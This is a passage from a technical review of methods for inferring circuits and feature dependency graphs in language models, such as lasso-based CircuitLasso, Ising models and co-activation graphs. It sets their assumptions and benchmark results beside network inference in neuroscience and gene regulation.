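The standard theorems assume independent samples, but researchers usually record many tokens from each text. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and much of their context, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the previous 500 tokens' activations could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activations. Some of this is automatic, because a combination of 500 vectors can partly match any vector in a space of a few thousand dimensions. But the activations were much more predictable than an artificial comparison signal. Their correlations also changed with position in the text, and they occupied more dimensions at later positions, so activations at different positions do not come from the same distribution.

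Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how the similarity between two tokens' activations changes with the distance between the tokens. In five language models, the similarity generally extended over longer distances in deeper layers. At large distances it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Shuffling the tokens of a text removed the short-range pattern and left this constant part.

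Persistent SAE features explain some of the similarity. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed one persistent feature's direction from a stretch of tokens where the feature was active, the similarity fell by 3–13%. Removing a briefly active feature changed it by less than 1%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction continues after the feature switches off, and fades more slowly in natural text than in shuffled text.

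A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose that any two tokens in a text have a correlation of ρ in each recorded variable, and that the variables are Gaussian and unrelated to one another. For estimating a covariance between two variables, *T* tokens from one text are then worth about

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ²)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 tokens are worth 91. With ρ = 0.3, they are worth only 11. A formula or theorem that counts every token as a sample would therefore be much too confident, and a lasso penalty based on it would be too small.

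This condition is easy to meet with more computation. A researcher can record activations for one token from each text, at a fixed position or where the behaviour occurs. Spreading the tokens over more texts also helps. Liu and Han sampled a million tokens from 10,000 documents, about 100 from each, which would be equivalent to half a million independent samples if ρ were 0.1. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtract each text's average activation, which removes the constant part of the dependence. This is less suitable for circuits because the average includes later tokens, which cannot influence earlier ones.

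### Does irrepresentability hold?

No one seems to have published a calculation of irrepresentability on a language model's activations. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) come closest in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where they write that the condition is "necessarily violated" in the dictionaries used for language models because these have more features than dimensions. That claim is too strong, since the earlier example with three colours in two dimensions also has more features than dimensions, but meets the condition whenever only one colour is present. Their claim also concerns reading features from an activation vector, whereas finding edges depends on how the features' activations correlate.

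There are still reasons to expect violations, especially from broad features that overlap with many narrow ones. For example, a unit might have 50 rare, uncorrelated inputs, each active on 0.1% of tokens and each with a positive effect. Another feature is active on 10% of tokens, including all those where any of the 50 is active. With every feature rescaled to variance 1, its correlation with each input is only 0.095, but the irrepresentability sum is about 4.7, above the limit of 1. If the effects had random signs, the sum would typically be about 0.7, below the limit.

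The quote-closing circuit would be a good place to test the condition, because its edges are known:

1. Run the weight-sparse model on several thousand pieces of code and record every unit that could feed a chosen node of the circuit.
2. Rescale the recorded units to variance 1, and let S be the node's true inputs.
3. Compute the irrepresentability sum for each of the other units.
4. Count how many sums lie outside the range from −1 to 1, and check whether the lasso selects those units.

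The calculation takes little compute because it only requires inverting the covariance matrix of S. The result could depend on whether S contains only the circuit's edges or every non-zero weight into the node, so both are worth trying. The choice of tokens also matters because the model stores single and double quotes in separate channels. If the researcher records only opening quotes, exactly one channel is active each time. If each channel also has the same strength every time it is active, the two are perfectly correlated and the matrix has no inverse. Including other tokens would avoid this.

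| Condition | Status in language models | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear units | Fails. Harmless for Gaussian inputs unless the average slope is zero, as it can be for products | Proof by Neykov and colleagues; gated MLPs and attention multiply activations |
| Gaussian data | Fails, especially for SAE features | Features are rarely active; Liu and Han found SAE directions less Gaussian than random ones |
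| Few inputs per unit | Plausible for single tasks, but uncertain across varied texts | About 200 neurons for verb agreement in Arora and colleagues; low reuse of neurons in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| Well-conditioned covariances | Fails in many raw residual streams; removing the dominant direction helps | One or two directions hold most of the variance in some models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* |
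| Independent samples | Fails for tokens from one text; holds for one token from each of many unrelated texts | Long-lasting similarity in Cagnetta and Acevedo |
| Irrepresentability | Unknown | No direct calculation; common features that overlap with many rare inputs could violate it |

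## What has been found when these methods are run on language models?

Nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary language model, so researchers have nothing to check an inferred circuit against. Yin and colleagues therefore tested CircuitLasso, their lasso-based method, on small transformers trained to contain a known circuit.

### CircuitLasso step by step

For attention and MLP components, the procedure is as follows:

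1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the outputs of the chosen components.
2. Average each recorded number over all the tokens in a prompt, so that each prompt gives one row of data.
3. Put the components in the order in which the model computes them, with attention before the MLP in each layer.
4. Run a lasso regression of each recorded number on all the numbers from earlier components.
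5. Infer the edges between components from the coefficients that connect them.

Imposing the order splits the problem into separate regressions and makes cycles impossible. Yin and colleagues point out that because CircuitLasso doesn't estimate the order, it can't benefit from the growing variances that made some algorithms look good on simulated data.

Averaging over tokens keeps the data small, but it discards the position of each signal. In the quote-closing circuit, an attention head copies the type of quote mark from the opening position to the closing one. After averaging, the original signal and its copy would each be a single number for the whole prompt, and the data would not show that one came from an earlier position.

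### Transformers with known circuits

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built the test models, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, they started from short programs and used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights. A compiled transformer's circuit is known exactly, but most of its weights and activations are zero, so it is a poor stand-in for a trained model.

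They therefore trained new transformers to use the same circuits. During training, they repeatedly replaced one component's activation with its value from a different input. If the component had a counterpart in the program, they rewarded the model for changing its output as the program would. Otherwise, they rewarded it for leaving its output unchanged. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the resulting model's weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

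Yin and colleagues used the 16 main program-based models and one model for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored each inferred circuit by its structural Hamming distance (SHD), which is the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to get the true graph. Here the order is known, so SHD is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones.

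CircuitLasso was compared with two gradient-based methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much the model's output would change if one edge carried its value from a deliberately corrupted prompt. EAP-ig does the same but averages the gradients over several points between the original and corrupted values, which makes the estimate less sensitive to curvature.

In the table, SHD on the 16 program-based models is an average of the per-model results that Yin and colleagues report. The last row is for a method that reports no edges. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the method reports. Both cover only the 16 program-based models.

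| Method | SHD, all 17 models | SHD, 16 models | Seconds per model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16.3 | 0.705 | 0.398 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49.1 | 0.852 | 0.491 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33.7 | 0.514 | 0.299 |
| No edges | – | 3.31 | – | – | 0 |

As Yin and colleagues set out to show, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. But neither was accurate, and none of the three methods recovered any of the 16 circuits exactly. The circuits have only 53 edges in total, and nine of them have just two each, so an empty graph already gets a low error count (SHD). CircuitLasso made 29% fewer errors than an empty graph, and EAP-ig made 34% fewer. On five circuits, CircuitLasso did no better than an empty graph.

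Most of the errors were missed edges. Across all the circuits, CircuitLasso found about 23 of the 53 edges and added 7 false ones, so about 76% of the edges it reported were real. EAP-ig found about 27 and added 9, for almost the same precision. EAP-ig's precision is higher in the table because the table averages over circuits, and the three circuits where CircuitLasso found no edges each count as a precision of zero. A researcher could put some trust in an edge that CircuitLasso reported on these models, but could conclude little from a missing edge.

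All 7 false edges came from two circuits, and EAP-ig had the same numbers of false and missed edges on both. All three methods missed at least one edge in every circuit. Since regression and gradients use quite different evidence, these shared failures may partly come from the benchmark, for instance from edges that hardly matter on the test prompts. Gupta and colleagues found that setting components outside a circuit to zero affected the output, and they acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

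The IOI model has a large effect on the averages. Judging from the two SHD columns, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on it, and EAP made about 12. EAP therefore did best on the only circuit that comes from a study of a language model, although this version is simplified and uses a six-layer model with a 64-dimensional residual stream.

### How hard was the test?

InterpBench should be easier for a correlational method than an ordinary language model. Each of its models performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say their training makes the components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A constant activation cannot correlate with anything, so it cannot produce a false edge. In an ordinary model, thousands of components outside the circuit vary from text to text. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these benchmark models will not give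 reliable circuits in leading language models.

EAP was also a weaker baseline than it looks. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, which may explain why plain EAP had already done badly on the benchmark. Yin and colleagues did not run ACDC, which intervenes on edges directly and was the best method in Gupta and colleagues' tests, though it was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-ig.

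The data were also not purely observational, because someone who knew the task had designed the variation in the inputs, although no one set a component's activation by hand. EAP needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, where the corruption changes the information the task depends on. For a fair comparison, Yin and colleagues gave CircuitLasso both sets of prompts, pooled into one data set. Ordinary text would vary the task-relevant information less and everything else more.

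Pooling can also create correlations. Suppose two components have no influence on each other, and each has a variance of 1 within each set of prompts. If both are higher by 2 on the clean prompts, their correlation in the pooled data is 0.5. The regression can remove this correlation only if the earlier components it includes account for the difference between the two sets.

Yin and colleagues respond to such problems by limiting what they claim. They describe the linear model as a surrogate for the transformer's computation and don't rely on any identifiability theorem. They aim to recover a "dependency skeleton", a list of which components influence which others, and warn against reading the coefficients as exact causal effects. They argue that a real nonlinear influence will generally leave a non-zero linear coefficient. In support, they report that a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso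 found similar skeletons, with a slightly lower mean SHD of 2.84 at 3.7 times the running time.

This is a reasonable defence of the linear approximation, apart from exceptions such as products of activations. It does not address omitted variables, because the nonlinear version uses the same recorded components and would find many of the same false edges. A skeleton also has to be mostly right about which edges exist to be useful.

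### SAE features in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, where there is no known correct circuit to compare the results with. They used 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. The SAE at each of the 12 layers had 32,768 features, and they regressed each layer's features on those of the layer before, which gives more than a billion candidate edges between each pair of neighbouring layers.

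Yin and colleagues trained a final regression to predict the linguists' judgement from the features of GPT-2's last layer. The circuit therefore ends in their classifier rather than in GPT-2's own next-token prediction.

Many of the displayed edges are easy to interpret. One path follows words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. This kind of edge is probably real, but it may involve little computation. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a signal persists unless something removes it.

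Another edge joins a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to sentences that contain both kinds of word, such as "He said that himself was hungry." In GPT-2, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a feature that becomes active at "hungry" cannot influence one active at "himself". A regression on separate tokens might exclude this edge, but averaging over the sentence gives both features positive values in the same row.

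Averaging activations over each sentence also makes sentence length a hidden common cause of the features' averages. The "-self" feature has an activation of 1.53 at "himself" in "Kiss himself." and 1.35 in "He said that himself was hungry." The first activation is only 13% higher, but its sentence average is 81% higher (0.305 versus 0.169) because the sentence has fewer tokens. Any two features that are each active on one token per sentence will have higher averages in shorter sentences, so they will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

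Yin and colleagues also mention a path from eating to hunger. This path may be correct even though people eat because they are hungry, since a circuit describes how the model computes its features, and a model could well use words about eating to infer hunger.

The penalty did not make the final step very sparse. Yin and colleagues chose the penalty value that gave the best accuracy on held-out sentences, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this kind of choice can select false variables. About 14% of the features (4,600) still had coefficients above 0.41. The five largest coefficients ranged from 10.5 to 12.3, so there was no sharp drop after the first few. Held-out accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 69.1% when a much stronger penalty had removed almost all the coefficients, so the features add little to the prediction that the circuit is supposed to explain.

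### Ablating features and ablating edges

To check these circuits, Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 itself, removing their normal contribution while the model ran. They measured how well the prediction held up when only the circuit's features remained, and how much it degraded without them. CircuitLasso's features did about as well as those from SHIFT, a method that selects features by estimating the effects of interventions. For this comparison, Yin and colleagues excluded both SAE reconstruction errors and features of the attention and MLP outputs from SHIFT's circuits.

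This is evidence that the regression selects features that matter. It does not test the edges, because two circuits with the same features and different edges would get the same score.

In a separate test, Yin and colleagues deleted edges from the fitted linear model by setting their coefficients to zero. A small set of edges accounted for most of the linear model's predictions. Because the test did not intervene on GPT-2, a spurious edge with a large coefficient, such as the one from hunger to "-self", could look important even if the corresponding intervention in GPT-2 had no effect.

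Sparse regression was more successful in a practical task that did not involve a multi-layer circuit: predicting people's professions from short biographies, using training data in which profession was strongly tied to gender. Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse linear classifier to the SAE features of one layer, identified the gender-related features by hand and set them to zero. With Gemma 2 9B and a retrained classifier, CircuitLasso reached 96.9% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 96.0% for SHIFT. CircuitLasso took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056. Sparse regression can therefore be a fast way to find relevant features, even if the edges between features are unreliable.

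### A lasso graph of 131,072 features

Another approach is to estimate the conditional-dependence graph among the features of a single SAE. One experiment did this for an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, using random passages of web text. It first used ordinary correlations to choose a limited number of candidate neighbours for each feature, then ran neighbourhood selection and kept an edge between two features only if each was selected in the other's regression.

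The whole procedure was repeated on 30 random samples. For each sample, a control run shuffled every feature's values independently, which destroys any relation between features. The table shows how many edges appeared in at least a given number of the 30 runs.

| Runs in which the edge appeared | Real data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
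| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A single run is untrustworthy, since shuffled data produced almost as many edges as real data. Noise is expected because each run used only 200 activation samples per feature. Even with independent Gaussian predictors, Wainwright's threshold implies that 200 samples are enough to find only about 8 neighbours among 131,071 candidates. Requiring an edge to appear twice removes most of the noise, and the controls suggest that only about 3.5% of the 57,047 remaining edges are due to chance.

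The 302 edges that appeared every time connect 227 features. Many of these edges join pairs or very small groups of features that mostly seem to be duplicates of one feature. Some larger groups match recognisable pieces of grammar, including nine features for possessive pronouns and their contexts, and five for "has been". The largest group has 98 features, and parts of it have no obvious theme.

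### What resampling can establish

An edge that keeps reappearing is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but the thresholds are rather arbitrary. An edge with a 90% chance of being found in each run has only a 4% chance of appearing in all 30, so the list of 302 must leave out many edges that are almost as reliable. An edge with only a 5% chance per run still has a 45% chance of appearing at least twice.

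Resampling cannot detect errors that every sample shares, such as the lasso's selection of x₃ in the earlier example. An unrecorded topic that activates two features would also produce the same false edge in every sample. Shuffling doesn't help with these errors, because it removes the misleading correlations along with the genuine ones. The samples came from one corpus and one SAE, so a different corpus or SAE training seed could give different edges. Applying the method to an untrained network would be a stricter control than shuffling.

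All these features belong to the same layer, which is a larger problem for finding circuits. An SAE computes them in parallel from one activation vector, so none of them is an input to another. An edge between two of them may reflect duplicated features, a shared cause in an earlier layer or a regularity of English, but it cannot be a step in the model's computation. Finding circuit edges would require regressions between layers, as in CircuitLasso.

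In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) also found stable results without identifying a mechanism. For each of 2,048 SAE features in GPT-2 small, they built a graph of the tokens that tend to appear together when the feature is active, then clustered the features by the shapes of their graphs. The clusters hardly changed with different settings and random seeds. But when they checked whether features in the same cluster responded to the same type of token, counting tokens worked better, with 85% agreement compared with 76% for the graphs. They do not claim that their clusters reveal mechanisms.

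### Comparing edges with decoder directions

In the Gemma experiment, the strength of an edge was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of the two features' directions. This doesn't count for or against the lasso, because *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two features' directions can be completely unrelated to the similarity of their activations. Two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly.

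Similar directions are weak evidence for a circuit edge too. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two earlier features can jointly activate a later one even when neither has a direction close to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which an SAE learns a direction that closely matches a real feature, but the corresponding SAE feature almost never activates.

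### An Ising model of SAE features

Because the precision matrix can be misleading for features that are either on or off, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It records each feature as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of features a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum is over all pairs. The number hᵢ sets how often feature *i* is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between features *i* and *j*. If every pattern of features is possible, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when the two features are independent given all the others. The couplings therefore do for on-off data what the precision matrix does for Gaussian data.

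Fitting the model directly is impractical, because the probabilities have to be normalised over every possible pattern. The conditional probabilities are much simpler. Dividing the probability that feature *i* is on by the probability that it is off, with all the others fixed, cancels the normalising constant and gives

log-odds of feature i = 2hᵢ + 2 Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

This is a logistic regression of one feature on the others. Switching feature *j* from off to on adds 4Jᵢⱼ to the log-odds that feature *i* is on, so a coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Bhalla and colleagues fitted all these regressions together, with the same coupling in both directions. They chose the amount of regularisation using a criterion that penalises extra couplings more heavily when there are more candidate couplings.

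The Ising model is better than correlation at detecting when rare features exclude each other. The correlation between such features is close to zero, but their coupling can be strongly negative. Estimating that coupling still takes millions of tokens. The model also ignores how strongly a feature is active. Its independence theorem does not strictly apply to an SAE that limits the number of active features per token, because the limit makes many activation patterns impossible.

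Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find not circuits but groups of features that together represent a curved concept. They first tried the method on synthetic data with a known answer. They placed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, added four of them together for each data point, and trained SAEs with 512 features on two million points. When the SAE used about 8 to 16 features per point, the couplings formed clear blocks that matched the shapes. The blocks were weak with fewer active features and fragmented with more.

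The next experiment compared five measures of similarity between features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using three features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature). The Ising couplings separated the concepts well, while decoder cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. The probability that one feature is active given that another is active did about as well as the Ising couplings, even though it does not adjust for any other features. With only nine features, the comparison is too small to show whether that adjustment is worth the extra computation.

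The method, applied to the SAE without labels, found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues also changed the model's activations along the curves for several concepts and saw the output change smoothly, for example from one day of the week to the next. These interventions used the main directions of variation in the activations, so they are evidence for the curves but do not test the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues think such groups can be recovered after training, but not reliably, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

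### Co-activation graphs with ablation tests

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested correlation graphs by intervening in Gemma 2 2B. They built a separate graph for each prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China. They kept the five most active SAE features at each token and layer, and joined two features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They then removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and split each graph into connected components.

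Setting a component's features to zero usually had little effect, but two or three components per prompt typically changed the output much more than the rest. Deng and colleagues then tried to replace one idea with another, for instance by removing the component for China and amplifying the one for Nigeria to make the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer. A concept is a country or word, and a relation is what the prompt asks about it.

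| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Facts about countries, using only the most influential feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |

The country results are strong evidence that these groups of features affect the answer. Deng and colleagues chose which components to use by hand, with different rules for different tasks, so the results are weaker evidence for the method that found the groups. For translation and verbs, they had to merge several components to represent one concept or relation.

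The results provide even less evidence about the edges. Each prompt has only about 30 tokens, and many features are active on just one or two of them. Two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever their strengths. An edge may therefore mean only that both features respond to the word "China". Deng and colleagues compared their components with single features, but a more informative comparison would be with a group of the same size, chosen without the graph from features active on the same word. If that group worked equally well, the edges would have added nothing.

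Testing an edge between features in two layers means changing the earlier feature, running the model and measuring the later one. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) ran this test on SAEs in neighbouring layers of three small Pythia models. Each SAE keeps a fixed number of features per token, usually 16. In 74–89% of cases across five pairs of SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE kept. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the next layer.

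These results make it harder to check a correlation-based graph of SAE features against the gradient-based graphs that researchers often build. The usual gradient graph assumes that the selection stays the same. On one pair of SAEs, its median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Updating the selection reduced the error to 0.121.

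The competition for places also affects recorded activations. If an upstream feature raises one downstream feature, another can drop out of the selection even though the information in the model has not changed. A regression could include an edge for this effect, and an ablation would confirm it, but the effect would come partly from the SAE. In Li's experiments, the graph that predicted the SAE features more accurately was worse at predicting how the model's own output changed on a test of subject-verb agreement.

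## How well do these methods recover known networks in brains, genes and proteins?

Biologists have inferred networks from correlations for decades and can sometimes check the answer. Their best results are for proteins, where most of the strongest inferred links are real. Results for neurons and genes are much more mixed, even in simulations that record every cell.

### The connectomics challenge

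Calcium imaging records thousands of neurons at once by making them glow more brightly when they fire. *First Connectomics Challenge* (2015) reports on a contest in which 143 entrants were asked to work out which neurons were connected from simulated recordings of this kind. Each network had 1,000 neurons and about 15,000 directed connections, or 1.5% of the possible ones. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (2017) describes the data as an hour of brightness values per network, sampled every 20 milliseconds.

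The winners, Sutera, Joly and colleagues, used partial correlation (*Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging*, 2014). They first filtered the signals to pick out sudden rises in brightness, and gave less weight to moments when much of the network was active. They then inverted the covariance matrix. They did not need a sparsity penalty because they had about 180,000 time points for each of the 1,000 neurons.

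The table shows their results averaged over four networks. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random real connection above a random absent one. AUPRC is roughly the average precision as the list of reported connections grows until it includes every real one.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, tuned for the challenge | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Partial correlation, simple filters | 0.93 | 0.32 |
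| Random forest (GENIE3) | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Transfer entropy (the organisers' baseline) | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary correlation, filtered | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Partial correlation, unfiltered | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.015 |

The challenge ranked entrants by AUROC, which makes the winning result look better than it was. Absent connections outnumber real ones by 66 to 1, so even with an AUROC of 0.94, the average real connection ranks below more than 57,000 absent ones, nearly four times the number of real connections. The AUPRC of 0.40 is a better guide. It falls short of 1 partly because partial correlation gives both directions of a connection the same score. Sutera and colleagues calculated that even a perfect undirected graph would have an AUPRC of only 0.789 on one of the networks.

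Adjusting for the other neurons clearly helped, but filtering mattered more. Partial correlation without filtering did worse than ordinary correlation with it. Sutera and colleagues believe their tuned version overfits the simulator, and they expect the simpler version to work equally well on new data. Other approaches also worked well, since the top four teams in *KAGGLE (leaderboard results)* scored within 0.0021 of one another.

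### Strongly correlated neurons

*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) reports a misclassification rate below 1% for 1,000 simulated neurons under ideal conditions. Its method fits a statistical model of firing directly to spike times, so it avoids the blurring of calcium imaging.

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that this kind of success is fragile. Even with data from every neuron in a simulated network, the inference methods reported false connections between strongly correlated but unconnected neurons whenever the model used for inference differed from the network's true dynamics, and more data does not correct this bias.

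A small example shows why strong correlation matters. Let *y* equal *x* plus noise, and let *z* be correlated with *x* but have no effect on *y*. Both *x* and *z* have variance 1. The recording of *x* contains an independent error of variance 0.1, which the regression ignores. With unlimited data, regressing *y* on the recorded *x* and *z* gives these coefficients:

| Correlation of x and z | Coefficient of x (true value 1) | Coefficient of z (true value 0) |
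|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The recording error is the same in every row. It has little effect when the correlation is weak, but at a correlation of 0.95 the false connection is almost as strong as the real one. SAE activations contain errors of this kind, so two features that are active on nearly the same tokens could easily produce a false connection like the one in the last row.

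Strong coupling in one part of a network also damages estimates elsewhere. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a simulation in which a few "command" neurons strongly drove the rest. Many neurons then fired together, and the estimates no longer matched the true connections, even among the weakly coupled neurons. Without the command neurons, the firing patterns were varied enough to estimate the weights.

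### Noise and timing

The same wiring can be easy or hard to recover, depending on the network's activity. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulated cultures of 512 neurons, varying the background noise and the strength of the excitatory connections. It inferred links with transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past activity helps predict another's.

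Recovery was generally best when neither noise nor coupling dominated. Too much noise made the neurons fire almost at random, while too much coupling made the whole network fire in bursts, which make direct influences hard to distinguish from indirect ones. Even in the best conditions, with the strictest threshold, only 43–53% of the inferred links were real, depending on the length of the neurons' axons. This was still far better than chance, since only 1–4% of possible links existed. A method that adjusts for all the other neurons might do better, as partial correlation did in the connectomics challenge. Longer simulations might also help, since each lasted only 200 seconds.

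Timing can help to separate direct links from indirect ones. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, start from the fact that every synapse smooths the signal it passes on. An influence that crosses one synapse therefore produces a faster correlation than an influence that crosses two or three. At high frequencies only the direct connections matter, and for neurons *i* and *j*

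Cᵢⱼ ≈ Vᵢⱼ Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢᵢ Vⱼᵢ*

Here C is the covariance at a given frequency, Vᵢⱼ is the effect of *j* on *i*, and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time. Signals take time to travel between neurons, so the effects of *j* on *i* and *i* on *j* appear at opposite time lags and can be estimated separately. Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons and recovered connections among 200 of them from 5.6 hours of activity.

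This approach tolerates unrecorded neurons and some shared outside inputs, because their effects also fade at high frequencies. But the theory requires that the network not fire in synchrony, and it assumes that each neuron has its own independent source of fluctuation. The approach would not transfer easily to a transformer, because a component's direct effect on a later layer and its indirect effects through the layers between them arrive in the same forward pass, with no difference in speed to tell them apart.

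Independent noise also helped in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, in which Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld simulated the fruit fly's visual system. They specified which of the 13,741 neurons were connected and trained a model to predict changes in each neuron's voltage. At the highest noise level, the estimated weights of the 434,122 connections explained 99% of the variance in the true weights. Noise improved recovery more than any single training setting did. Without noise, all the variation comes from what the simulated fly sees, much as all the variation in a language model's activations comes from the text.

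The wiring diagram made the task far easier by reducing about 189 million possible connections to 434,122. The method still recovered the true connections after Allier and colleagues added four false candidates for every real one, so the diagram did not have to be exact. A transformer's layer order also rules out candidates, but it leaves far more of them.

### Recordings from real brains

*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) fitted similar models to recordings from living animals. Each model predicted whether one neuron was active from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity at the same moment, passed through a logistic function. The method added inputs one at a time, always choosing the most informative, and stopped once the model predicted the neuron's correlations with all the remaining neurons.

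| Recording | Neurons | Inputs needed (median) | Share of variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | Over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

The inferred weights in the hippocampus resemble real synapses in four ways: they are sparse, a few are far stronger than the rest, positive and negative weights are about equally common, and the weight from one neuron to another differs from the weight in the reverse direction.

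This is weak evidence that the individual connections are right. The stopping rule favours sparsity, and weights often differ between the two directions even in regressions that contain no causal information. In an ordinary linear regression, they differ whenever the two variables have different residual variances. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect unrecorded neurons and other shared influences, and leaves open how they relate to the actual synapses. The roundworm would be a good animal in which to study this, because biologists have mapped its wiring.

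Lynn also found that removing nearly 90% of the inputs to the hippocampal models had little effect on how much the models explained. With that much redundancy, accurate prediction is weak evidence of which inputs are connected to the neuron.

### Genes in bacteria and yeast

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on or off. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes through their messenger RNA (mRNA), the working copies that cells make of genes, and look for correlations between each transcription factor's gene and its possible targets. The candidate causes, here the transcription factors, are known in advance, as they are in a transformer with known layers.

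Marbach, Costello and colleagues, in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, report the results of the DREAM5 challenge, which compared 35 methods on simulated data and on data from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. The entrants did not know which organisms the data came from. *KBoost* lists later benchmark scores for two of the methods, GENIE3 and *TIGRESS*. GENIE3, one of the two best overall, uses random forests. *TIGRESS* combines a lasso-type regression with stability selection.

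| Data | Genes | GENIE3 AUROC | GENIE3 AUPRC | TIGRESS AUROC | TIGRESS AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,643 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| *E. coli* | 4,511 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Yeast | 5,950 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The simulated network copied the structure of the known *E. coli* network, so the gap between the first two rows suggests that simulated benchmarks can overstate performance on real data, although incomplete knowledge of the real network may account for some of the gap. On yeast, both methods ranked links hardly better than chance. Marbach and colleagues found that a transcription factor's mRNA tends to correlate with that of its targets in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells regulate many proteins after making the mRNA. The yeast experiments therefore measured the wrong quantity, and no amount of such data would have helped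 much.

The challenge also showed that sparse regression tends to miss one of the links in a feed-forward loop, where one factor affects a gene both directly and through a second factor. This happens because the two factors are correlated. Methods based on correlation found these loops more reliably but added more false links to simple chains. Transformers contain many feed-forward loops, because a component can affect a later layer both through the residual stream and through the layers in between.

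Several teams used the same lasso regression and got very different results. Unlike the worst regression methods, the best ones all resampled the data. The average of all the teams' rankings was more reliable than any single method, placing first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. Methods were better at finding a transcription factor's targets when they used data from experiments in which biologists had deleted that factor.

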